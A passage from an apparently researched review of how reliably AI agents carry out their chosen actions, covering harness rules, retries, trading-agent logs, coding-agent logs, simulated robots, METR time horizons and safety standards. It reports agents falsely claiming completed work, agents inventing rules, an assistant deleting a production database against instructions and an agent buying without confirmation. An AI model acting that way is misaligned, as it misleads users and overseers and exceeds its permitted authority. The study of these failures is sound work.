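Agarwal and Jain's randomised experiment gives better evidence. They wanted to know whether a rule's content matters or whether interrupting an agent at the right moment is enough. They tested Terra under five conditions, in random order, on 14 tasks that its rules covered and 16 that they did not.

One condition had the real rules and another had none. In the third, a sham rule interrupted the agent at the same moments as the real rules, but with general advice to review its work. In the fourth, the harness always prompted the agent to verify its work, and in the fifth, to reconsider its solution. The table gives results for the 14 tasks, with two attempts at each. The last column counts attempts in which the agent took the step the relevant rule was meant to produce, such as restarting the server separately. It excludes four attempts per condition that the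 automatic check couldn't classify.

| Condition | Attempts passed | Intended step taken |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 11 of 28 | 11 of 24 |
| Real rules | 17 of 28 | 22 of 24 |
| Sham rules | 10 of 28 | 13 of 24 |
| Always verify | 11 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
| Always reconsider | 12 of 28 | 12 of 24 |

The agent's success rate was 25 percentage points higher under the real rules than under the sham rules, with a 95% interval of 7 to 46. The researchers had chosen this comparison in advance, and its p-value was 0.061, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect on behaviour is much clearer, since the agent took the intended step nearly always under the real rules and only about half the time otherwise. Even so, ten of the 22 attempts that included the step failed. In one task, the agent had to rewrite a program so that it behaved exactly like the original. It compared the two programs,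 as the rule required, but couldn't find a version that matched.

For rules that block commands, the sham gave advice instead of blocking, because repeatedly blocking an agent without a specific reason could leave it stuck. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of those rules' wording from the effect of the block. The 14 tasks came from the set that the researchers had studied when writing the rules, so the experiment shows that specific instructions can prevent known failures but doesn't show whether the same rules would help with new ones. Agarwal and Jain disclose that they co-founded the company that develops the software, and they have published their data.

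The server rule also worked on the other two models. On seven tasks with three attempts each, it raised successes from 7 to 19 out of 21 for Sol and from 11 to 19 for Luna, measured against comparison runs on the same day. Seven tasks are too few to estimate the size of the benefit elsewhere, but the size and direction of the change make this the most convincing result for any single rule.

Broad rules cost more than narrow ones. Terra's rules triggered on 15 of the 87 tasks and barely changed the total cost. Sol's triggered on 81 and raised the cost by almost half. Sol's average time per attempt rose from 289 to 404 seconds. General reminders may do harm. On the 16 tasks that the specific rules didn't cover, Terra passed 16 of 32 attempts when the harness always told it to verify its work and 20 of 32 with no intervention, although a difference of four attempts could easily be chance. Agarwal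 and Jain also dropped several broad rules during development because tasks tended to break when the rules triggered.

### Retrying a failed command

A harness can also send a failed command again. Suppose a refund command works 90% of the time, failures are independent, and the harness retries once whenever it detects a failure. The refund eventually goes through 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99% of the time if the harness detects every failure, 94.5% if it detects half of them, and 90% if it detects none. A harness that relies on error codes would never retry a command that returns a success code without doing anything, like the clean-up command that removed no files.

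The retries in the computer-use study had a similar advantage. They raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs by about 10 percentage points without specific feedback and about 18 with it. But the simulated user who gave the feedback had access to signals from the benchmark's scoring program. A real user might not notice that a file had the wrong format, and the agent would then have no reason to try again.

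A harness can also treat a successful command as a failed one. Suppose it handles 1,000 refunds, the command works 90% of the time, and 2% of the successful refunds lose their confirmation. If the harness retries every unconfirmed refund once, it will complete about 90 of the 100 failed refunds but also pay about 16 customers twice. Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how easily the company can recover the extra payments.

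Checking the payment processor's records before retrying prevents most of these duplicates, because the harness sends a refund again only if the records don't show it. This takes about 118 look-ups for the 1,000 refunds if the harness checks only after an apparent failure. Checking after every refund takes at least 1,000 look-ups, but it also detects refunds that failed despite returning a success code. The extra look-ups take time, and a look-up can still happen before the refund appears in the records.

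Another safeguard is to make the command idempotent, so that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. "Set the total refund on order 4471 to 60 euros" is idempotent, while "refund another 60 euros" is not. A harness can also attach a unique key to each refund, so that the processor ignores a second request with the same key. This prevents duplicates without a look-up, but if the agent writes a fresh call and the harness gives it a new key, the processor will treat it as a new refund. Idempotent commands also don't detect failures, so if the processor silently drops the request, the customer gets no money until something prompts the harness to send it again.

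### Retry, repair or stop

Physical devices make these problems harder, because a robot can't always undo or safely repeat a movement. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that checks conditions before each action and effects after it. Each action a device can perform has a "contract" that lists the conditions it requires, its intended effect, the evidence needed to confirm that effect, and the rules to follow after an interruption. The system also records which effects it has confirmed and which are still uncertain. It keeps this record when the agent changes its plan, so the agent can't get around an uncertain result by proposing the same action again in a new plan.

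Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to pick up an object, open a cabinet, put the object inside and close the cabinet. If the robot tries to open the cabinet and a sensor shows it is still closed, the system can allow a retry. If the cabinet opens and later swings shut, opening it again is a repair, because the first attempt succeeded and something changed afterwards. If the robot puts the object down but no sensor can confirm where it is, the system won't allow another attempt to place it, and the robot has to look again or stop.

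An evaluator measuring enactment reliability needs the record of confirmed effects to tell whether a repeated "open" command followed a failed first attempt or a door that opened and then swung shut by itself. Counting every repeat as a failed first attempt would wrongly blame the robot's execution in the second case.

In the main comparison, the system completed all 14 simulated test conditions it was supposed to complete and sent no commands that broke the rules. In household simulations, it made all three repairs the tasks required. It also blocked all 50 calls to unavailable devices that agents made when they used the devices directly, and completed all 50 tasks it should have allowed.

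These samples are small. Even if the 14 conditions were independent and randomly chosen, 14 successes in a row would support a reliability of only about 81% or more, with 95% confidence. Three successful repairs would support only about 37% or more. The researchers designed the test conditions, so the results are better evidence that the method can work than of how often it would work in an ordinary house. The system also relies on every command passing through it and on each contract describing its device correctly. If a contract accepts the wrong evidence, the system will confirm effects that never happened.

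Stopping when the evidence is missing can also leave a task unfinished after the action itself succeeded, as when a robot places an object correctly but its camera is broken. For a payment or a dose of medicine, it is usually better to leave some tasks unfinished than to do one twice. If the action is harmless to repeat, such as switching on a lamp, the system could just send the command again.

Harnesses also need a limit on retries. Pan and colleagues list runaway retries among the ways an agent's loop can fail, and repeated requests can add load to a service that is failing because it is overloaded. Engineers should also log each attempt separately, because retries can hide a fault that is getting worse. If every failed command is retried once, a command that works 90% of the time has an enactment reliability of 99%. If the command's success rate drops to 70%, enactment reliability drops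 only to 91%, so an engineer who sees only the final result will miss most of the decline.

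## Records from deployed agents and robots

DX Terminal Pro was a 21-day event in which 3,505 language-model agents traded cryptocurrency with their users' money. For each decision, the organisers logged the agent's prompt, reasoning and tool call, the result of their own checks, and what happened to the trade. These logs contain almost everything an evaluator needs to measure enactment reliability. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.9% of submitted trades went through.

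Users put ether, the Ethereum network's currency, into a vault from which their agent could trade but not withdraw. They set five sliders for settings such as how often to trade and how much to spend at once, and could add written instructions. During normal trading, only the agents could choose what to buy and sell. About every five minutes, an agent received the latest prices, its holdings and its user's settings, and had to reply with exactly one tool call: buy, sell, or record an observation without trading. Software checked each call, for example to confirm that the vault held enough money, and submitted valid trades to a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. A trade settles when the blockchain carries it out. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B.

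### What the 99.9% covers

The harness called the model 7.5 million times, and about 300,000 of these calls (4%) led to an action on the blockchain. In most of the rest, the agent presumably chose not to trade, but some replies were malformed and the checks rejected others. Barton and colleagues exclude both kinds of reply from the 99.9% figure and don't publish how many there were.

The missing number could change the settlement rate considerably. If 1% of the model's replies were malformed or rejected trade attempts, there would be 75,000 of them, and about 80% of attempted trades would have settled. At 0.1%, there would be 7,500, and about 97.6% would have settled. Neither percentage would be the enactment reliability, because the checks probably rightly blocked some bad decisions, such as spending more than the user's limit. Calculating it would require a breakdown of the rejections by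 reason, which the organisers should be able to produce from their logs.

A settled trade can also differ from the one the agent chose. Prices move between the decision and the trade, and users could set their tolerance for this from 0.1% to 50%. At the widest setting, a trade at a far worse price than the agent expected would still count as a success. A trade in which the agent wrote the wrong amount would also count as a success. Large amount errors were probably uncommon, because agents spent about 2% of their available ether per trade at the lowest slider setting and about 95% at the highest.

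Failures may have clustered too. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. The largest wave of selling had 438 sales, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them. Prices change fastest at such moments, so a sale is probably more likely to miss its price limit and fail. The 21-day average could therefore hide a much higher failure rate in the few minutes when users most wanted their agents to sell.

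The organisers kept the model, the prompt template and the checks unchanged throughout, so the rate describes a single system. But Barton and colleagues built that system and took their figures from its logs. Outsiders can check the submitted trades on the public blockchain, but not the rejected calls, which never reached it.

### Failures found before the launch

The organisers revised the prompt 24 times in the three weeks before the launch. They ran test agents, used another language model to label 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning, and found five main problems.

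| Problem | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Agents justified sales with rules that didn't exist, such as "Rule A" | 57% of sales | 3% of sales |
| Agents declined to trade mainly because of the 2.3% fee | 32.5% of decisions not to trade | under 10% |
| Agents misunderstood a payout and sold a token they should have considered keeping | 4,938 sell orders in three hours | share of money invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |
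| Agents treated suggested numbers as targets | the most active slider setting produced less trading than the middle one | trading rose with each setting |
| Agents traded at fixed intervals, as if the time since the last trade were a signal | seen in samples | less common in samples |

All five are failures of belief or choice. An agent that invents a rule for selling and then sells has carried out its decision. In the payout case, the organisers periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders, so keeping a crashing token could be better than selling it. The prompt described the crash first, and the agents sold. If all 4,938 of those orders had settled, they would have improved the settlement rate.

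Small changes to the prompt had large effects on these choices. When the organisers moved the sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, keeping the model, wording and market the same, the share of reasoning samples that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%.

The activity slider is harder to classify. A user who picked the highest setting had decided that the agent should trade often, but the agent read the setting and chose not to trade. The system failed to enact the user's decision, although it correctly carried out the agent's own bad decision. The fix held up after launch, when agents at the lowest setting traded on 2.8% of calls and those at the highest on 16.8%.

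Barton and colleagues measured something closer to enactment in a separate internal test, in which models had to construct an ordinary buy or sell transaction on Ethereum. Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 96% of the time in March 2026. Adding a harness like the one in DX Terminal Pro, with checks on the model's replies and rules for retrying, raised Claude 4.6's rate to 99.9%.

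Barton and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the remaining unreliability lies outside the model. That seems right for this task, but they report no result for the older model with the harness, so the test doesn't show how much the newer model contributed. They also give no sample size, and supporting a claim of at least 99.9% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. They don't explain how they counted transactions that the harness rejected. If they left these out, as they did for the live event, part of the improvement could come from blocking bad transactions instead of completing good ones.

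### Tool-call errors in logs

Most of the other large logs come from programmers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, containing 2 million tool calls, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the versions the developers saved. This figure measures how useful the code was and is weak evidence about enactment, since an agent may have written a deleted line exactly as it intended.

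*AgentLogs* (2026) describes an even larger collection, with 28,487,431 tool calls by agents working on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The collection includes the agents' reasoning and each call's arguments and result, so researchers could compare what agents said they would do with what they did.

Published error rates for tool calls come mainly from tests. *BankerToolBench* (2026) gave agents investment banking tasks and counted a call as an error if its output indicated a failure. The error rate ranged from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the agents recovered from most of the errors in the same run. The rate varied even more between tools, from 0.3% for file operations to 5.2% for look-ups of company filings and 11.0% for typed commands. An agent's overall rate depends heavily on which tools its work requires, so a rate from banking may not apply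 to refunds.

These counts also depend on whether the software detects the error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, lists seven kinds of tool-call error from earlier research. Software can usually detect four of them: an invented function name, a wrong argument name, a wrong argument type and an unreadable format. It often accepts a wrong value or a repeated call, and it can't return an error for a call the agent never made. The counts can also include false alarms, because some commands return an error code for an ordinary result, such as a text search that finds nothing.

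Some errors in the logs start before enactment, with an agent's false belief. For example, an agent may correctly send a command to open a file that doesn't exist. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 records of coding agents trying to resolve software issues and looked for "hallucinated" tool calls, which rest on false assumptions about the agent's environment. At least one appeared in 46.6% of the failed attempts and 32.3% of the successful ones.

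### False completion in use

Developers complain about coding agents' false status reports far more often than about malformed commands. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and to sort them into overlapping types. In 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent misreported the status of its own work, and in 2.9% it issued a malformed command or tool call. The most common type, at 38.3%, was violating an explicit instruction.

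These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents make false reports. The 22.6% comes to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 per 100 sessions. Malformed commands come to about two per 100 sessions, which is surprisingly low for agents that make many tool calls per session, probably because agents usually notice and correct these errors themselves. A false report leaves the developer to discover the problem, and Tang and colleagues could count only the ones that developers noticed and objected to in the conversation. The true number is therefore probably higher than 18, although the labels are imperfect, since the model agreed with the researchers' labels for the type of problem 84% of the time.

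Tang and colleagues also found that complaints became less frequent over the period, while the share about false reports grew. The number of false reports could still have fallen. For example, if total complaints halve and the share about false reports rises from 20% to 30%, the number of complaints about false reports falls by a quarter.

Tests with an independent check don't depend on anyone noticing a failure. Advani found that among the types of agent that explicitly signal when they have finished, false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps. In the customer-service tasks, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, 79%, and its written reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of checking it. In the file-review tests of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 59% to 96% of incomplete reviews came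 with a misleading report, depending on the model. The agents that overclaimed also missed more of the defects the researchers had planted.

A user who reads "done" wants to know how likely the report is to be true, and none of these percentages measures that. Suppose an agent always reports its successes and falsely claims success in 75.8% of its failures. If it fails on 10% of tasks, about 8% of its reports of success will be false. If it fails on half of them, about 43% will be. The same agent's reports could therefore seem fairly trustworthy on routine work but be nearly useless on hard tasks.

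### How companies limit the damage

Companies that use agents seem to rely on short runs and human checks of the results. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. The survey covered 86 systems that were in production or on trial. The top challenge was reliability, meaning consistently correct behaviour over time, which includes good decisions as well as good execution.

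In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Small error rates compound less over so few steps. Production records are also limited evidence about long tasks, because companies avoid the conditions under which agents would fail most. These figures are about a year old, and companies may have allowed longer runs since then.

About three quarters of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents, and a similar share used no formal benchmark. People can recognise errors that automatic checks miss, but few teams are likely to review the thousands of actions needed to tell 99% reliability from 99.9%. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which is enough time for an automatic check such as reading back a record after changing it.

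Model updates are another difficulty. One of the interviewed teams kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break a workflow that depended on the old model's behaviour. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, found that instability after model updates and unreliable evaluation results were among their six main challenges. Both studies rely on people's accounts of systems they had built themselves, and in the second, 15 of the 20 participants worked at large technology companies. The 86 deployed systems also exclude any agent that a company dropped because it kept failing to act.

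### Simulated robots on the Moon

Physical actions fail more often than most software commands, and it is harder to find out whether they worked. Field records often don't separate poor choices of action from failures to carry them out. For example, the California figures that Pan, Hong and Xie analysed count how often self-driving cars left autonomous mode, which can include both a bad route and a brake that responded badly. Recent trials of robots with language-model planners separate these problems more clearly, but the two trials described here took place in simulation.

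Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, simulated a robot that repairs power equipment and delivers cargo at a base near the Moon's south pole. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, picks each action. A separate program allows or blocks the action, then uses sensor readings to judge whether it worked. Because the true state is available in the simulation, the researchers could also check those judgements. Of 2,177 physical actions, excluding ordinary driving, 84.7% had their full intended effect. The table gives the results for some of these actions.

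| Action | Times executed | Full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 172 | 51.7% |
| Pick up an item | 259 | 71.0% |
| Hand over cargo | 44 | 75.0% |
| Dock at a piece of equipment | 1,003 | 87.9% |
| Place an item | 153 | 93.5% |

The average depends on the mix of actions, and more than half of them were dockings. The figure for buttons may understate how well the arm worked, although the trial did include real misses. In several missions, a unit had a hidden fault, such as a failed battery, that would stop a reset from lasting. If the robot pressed the reset button before anyone had fixed the fault, the unit would not stay on even if the press was perfect.

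Most missions succeeded even though some actions failed. Under the researchers' preferred rules, the robot completed 25 of 27 runs of the harder missions, with a median of 24 physical actions per run. If each action worked 84.7% of the time and a single failure ruined the mission, only about 2% of 24-action missions would succeed. The robot did much better because it could try again and the language model varied its attempts. When the arm missed a reset button, a hand-written procedure repeated the same press and failed, whereas the language model moved the robot to a different distance or folded the arm away before pressing again.

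The robot could not pick items up from the ground, so retrying could not help after it dropped one there. It dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts to pick up or place them, and five runs failed because of these drops. For planning a mission, the rate of these unrecoverable failures matters more than the 84.7%.

Huang and colleagues focused mainly on actions that can't be undone. Their system, like Huawei's ADF-EA, withholds such an action until it has confirmed the necessary conditions. It withheld all 23 irreversible actions that came up before their conditions had been confirmed, and no hazardous action took place. A more permissive rule, which allowed any action not known to be unsafe, let all 21 of its unconfirmed actions go ahead. Eight were hazardous, and in six of these the robot tried to deliver cargo to a stand that was already occupied. The executor carried out the planner's instructions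 in all eight cases, so more faithful execution would not have prevented them.

The sensor readings were conclusive for 96.2% of the effects, and 0.26% of the conclusive readings were wrong. In one run, the robot completed its task but could not confirm it, so the system did not report success. For an irreversible task, this error is much safer than a false report of completion.

The researchers made the simulation easier than a real mission by stopping the mission clock while the model produced its answers. The model took a median of 16 seconds per call and 744 seconds per run. Some simulated units switched off again 30 seconds after a reset, so on a real base, an agent that needed two or three calls to respond could carry out the right action too late.

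### An underwater vehicle with a fixed plan

Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, separated planning from execution more cleanly. They simulated an underwater vehicle that had to inspect a wind turbine. They first scored the plans that three language models wrote, then gave the models one good four-step plan to execute: start the mapping software, calculate a path around the structure, follow the path, and move near the surface.

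GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, called the four actions in order and needed no help. On average, Qwen2.5 called 7.4 actions, 2.4 of them at the wrong time, and a person had to correct it 3.4 times. Llama3 did so badly that the researchers left out its results. It often wrote its calls in a format that the software couldn't read, and it kept making errors after people corrected it.

Yet Llama3 wrote a workable inspection plan in all five of its planning tests, though some included unnecessary steps. Qwen2.5 did so in four out of five. The example is small, with one short plan and no equipment faults, but it shows that the model that plans better can be worse at execution.

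*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks for physical agents and found that most concentrate on acting. Only three explicitly assess whether the agent verifies the outcome of its actions. The others don't measure this ability separately from overall success, so a robot that places an object correctly by luck scores the same as one that checks.

### Reported incidents

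Rabanser and colleagues cite press reports of three well-known failures of deployed systems. An AI assistant from Replit, which makes software development tools, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

The chatbot only wrote an answer, so its failure was one of knowledge or judgement. In the Replit case, the assistant did delete the database. If it had decided to delete that database, it carried out its decision, which broke a written rule. If it had meant to delete something else, such as a test copy, it carried out the wrong action. Similarly, the agent that made the purchase may have decided to skip the confirmation, or it may have intended to ask and omitted the step. Settling either case would require a record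 of what the agent had chosen just before it acted.

Huang and colleagues recall that the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust in the soil in 2009 and became stuck. Months of commands failed to free it, and it never drove again. Whether the rover failed to carry out those commands depends on how one defines the action. It may have turned its wheels as commanded, but it never drove out of the soft ground.

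Incident reports, like Norman's collection of slips, can show what goes wrong but not how often. Journalists are probably also more likely to report a harmful action, such as deleting a database, than a missing one, such as a 60-euro refund that never arrives and usually leads to a customer service complaint. If so, omissions make up a much larger share of enactment failures than press coverage suggests.

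### Missing sessions and unrecorded decisions

Even a very large log can leave out the sessions that went worst. *AgentLogs* points out that developers had to install a logging tool and save its records for their sessions to appear in *SWE-chat*, which probably biases that collection towards successful work. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9. If 30% had been, it would be 51.2. They don't know the real share, so they can't use these figures to correct the average.

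Decisions that never led to a tool call are even harder to recover, because an evaluator has to find them in the agent's reasoning. Only about 6,600 of the almost 18,000 sessions in *SWE-chat* include reasoning traces. In the other sessions, the evaluator has only the agent's visible messages, where the decision may not appear.

DX Terminal Pro avoided part of this problem by requiring one tool call every time, with a separate call for doing nothing. The harness would record a reply with no call as malformed rather than as a decision to wait. But an agent that decided to sell and then recorded an observation by mistake would still appear to have chosen to wait. To find such cases, the organisers would have to compare the reasoning with the call in the millions of replies that led to no trade.

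## What execution reliability adds to the assessment of autonomous systems

An agent can choose well and still fail to carry out its choice, because execution depends on working conditions that a test of planning leaves out. Customers receive only the actions a system carries out, so a company or regulator should base approval on what the system does under those conditions, not on the quality of its plans. That justifies comparing an agent's decisions with its actions, even though the comparison takes more work than counting the tasks it finishes.

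An assessment should test both plans and execution, because plans matter even when the system doesn't carry them out. Some systems only give advice for a person to carry out, so their plans are their output. Plans also show what a system might do later. Suppose an agent decides to email customers' bank details to a stranger, but the harness can't parse its command. The email isn't sent, but approving the agent would be foolish, because the next harness update might make the command work.

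How often agents carry out their chosen actions also varies from system to system. In the underwater-vehicle simulation, Llama3 planned well but executed badly. In Wang's poker tests, the models nearly always took the action they had just written down. If an agent carries out 99.9% of its choices, a separate test of execution will rarely change whether a company should approve it, unless a single failure could be disastrous. But the company has to measure the rate to know it is that high.

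The evidence is strongest for the claim about working conditions. The same kinds of command reached their programs intact on Linux but damaged on Windows, so a high score in one setting is weak evidence about another. Rabanser and colleagues add that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its intended range of conditions. A company that needs only that range might reasonably prefer it to a more capable one.

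### Is end-to-end success enough?

Testers don't need a separate measure of execution reliability to find out how often a fixed system does the right thing in a fixed setting. They can run the whole system under its working conditions and count its successes, since bad choices and bad execution both lower the count. For example, a shop that will use one product unchanged, and wants to know how often its customers will get the right refund, needs only this end-to-end rate.

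The shop can't tell from the end-to-end rate what to repair, though. Suppose agent C chooses the right action 98% of the time and carries out 82% of its choices, while agent D chooses the right action 82% of the time and carries out 98%. If execution doesn't depend on whether the choice was right, both agents do the right thing in about 80% of cases. A new harness that raised both agents' enactment reliability to 99% without affecting their choices would raise C's success rate to 97% but D's to only 81%. The shop should buy the harness for C and look for a better model or clearer instructions for D.

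The critic is right that the shop should test the whole system again with the new harness, because a harness can change a model's choices as well as their execution. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, some models did worse when they had to write shell commands, even when the software delivered those commands intact. But building and testing a new harness costs money, and the shop can use the separate rates to judge in advance whether it is likely to be worth it.

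Separate reliability rates for each component can't replace an end-to-end test. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing although no single part has obviously failed. They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which the agents' separate rates would not show.

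### One success or every success

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) is then 1 - 0.7^10, or about 97%, while the chance of ten successes (pass^10) is about six in a million. Such an agent is useless for sending refunds but dangerous if the task is breaking into a company's network, because an attacker needs to get in only once. Low enactment reliability therefore offers little reassurance about harm when attempts are easy to repeat.

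Attempts are often not independent. In the extreme case, the agent would always get into 30% of networks and never into the rest, so ten attempts on one network would be no better than one. Real results lie in between, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes the owner of one well-defended network somewhat safer from repeated attempts, but it does much less to protect everyone else. An attacker who doesn't care which network to enter can try ten different ones, and again has about a 97% chance of getting into at least one.

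Failures matter more if defenders notice them. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out. An unnoticed failure changes nothing, so the attacker tries again. If the attempts are independent and the attacker keeps going until one side wins, the chance of eventual success is:

s / (s + (1 - s)d)

The table gives this chance for three agents.

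| Success per attempt | No failures noticed | 10% noticed | 50% noticed | All noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

Unreliable execution protects a target when the first failure ends the attack, but not when attackers can retry indefinitely without being noticed. Detection is safer to rely on than the agent's execution failures, because defenders control their own alarms, while an attacker can improve the agent's harness.

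The length of a harmful task is less of an obstacle than it seems if the agent can retry failed steps without anyone noticing. An agent that completes each step 95% of the time will finish a 50-step task only about 8% of the time if any error ruins the attempt, but about 88% of the time if it can retry each failed step once.

How testers should handle execution failures depends on the purpose of the test. Before its main test of a model, METR tries out harnesses on a small set of tasks and makes changes to remove spurious failures. This is the right approach for finding out what a model could do when skilled people use it. But a company that wants to predict the quality of its refund service should leave in every failure that its engineers won't remove.

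### The same model at 50% and 80%

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its corrections for noise imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. A user who needs an 80% success rate can therefore give the model tasks only about a tenth as long as a user who accepts 50%.

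That gap is wider than the simple model of many steps predicts. If each step had the same independent chance of failing, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon, which is nearly four hours. The gap is probably wider partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for an AI model, as GPT-5's results suggest, so it fails some short tasks nearly every time.

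Another part of the gap comes from how METR calculates the horizons. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate, and a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. This shrank the gap from about tenfold to between fourfold and fivefold, which is still large.

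METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method. For example, a rough calculation that extends the standard curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but leaving out the failures on short tasks raises it to about 4 minutes. Neither figure is a sensible guide to what the model can do 99% of the time.

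The required success rate can also change which model looks better. In METR's original results, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published. But its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes. The five-minute difference could easily be noise, but Opus 4.5's large lead at 50% had disappeared at 80%.

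All of these figures measure success at whole tasks, mostly in software. A poor approach and a mistyped command both count as failures, so a model's enactment reliability could be much higher than its success rate. The horizons depend heavily on the success rate a user requires, but they don't measure how many of the failures come from execution.

### How safety engineers set targets

Before engineers build safety equipment, they decide how often it may fail. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, covers functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. For functions that a plant seldom needs, the standard expresses this limit as the average probability of dangerous failure on demand, which for the boiler is the chance that the valve stays open when it should close. A valve that closes unnecessarily stops production,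 but this doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 1, a system may fail dangerously between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each further level divides both limits by ten, so the range for SIL 4 is once in 10,000 to once in 100,000. Rabanser and colleagues quote only the stricter limit for SIL 4. For equipment that works continuously, engineers instead set a rate per hour. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

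The reliability target for a safety function depends on the harm it has to prevent. Suppose the pressure in a boiler gets too high once every ten years, and the owner will accept one explosion in 5,000 years. The function may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which falls within SIL 2. If engineers estimate a failure probability of 0.0005 for the pressure sensor, 0.0001 for the controller and 0.003 for the valve, the total is about 0.0036, which is worse than the target of 0.002. Most of that total comes from the valve, so even a perfect sensor would not be enough to meet the target. Safety engineers therefore already practise separate assessment, by estimating failure probabilities for detection, decision and execution individually and then checking the total.

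The standard's method suits language-model agents better than its numerical targets do. Even the lowest level, SIL 1, requires a function to work at least nine times in ten, and METR's figures suggest that models achieve this only on quite short tasks. The standard's failure probabilities also mainly describe random hardware faults. For software, where the same input can trigger the same fault every time, the standard relies mostly on requirements for how engineers develop and test the software.

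Such targets are better suited to simple safeguards outside the model, such as a payment system that refuses any refund above 1,000 euros. Engineers can specify exactly what the safeguard must do and test it thousands of times. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but giving the agent as little authority as untrusted software, with checks that it cannot waive.

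### Qualifying the agent together with its reviewers

Many companies will have people check some of an agent's work, so the agent's success rate on its own isn't the rate their customers will experience. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing the agent and its reviewers as one system. In their main example, the company accepts the agent's answer if the agent's stated confidence is above a threshold and sends the case to a person otherwise. The success rate of the whole system is:

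R = c × a + (1 - c) × h

Here c is the share of cases that the company accepts without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the success rate of human review. The company uses one set of cases to find the threshold that meets its target with the least review. It then fixes the threshold and tests it on new cases. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound for R reaches the target.

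Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to whether it was right.

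Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, but no person reviewed them. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If reviewers were right only 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person, in which case the agent adds nothing.

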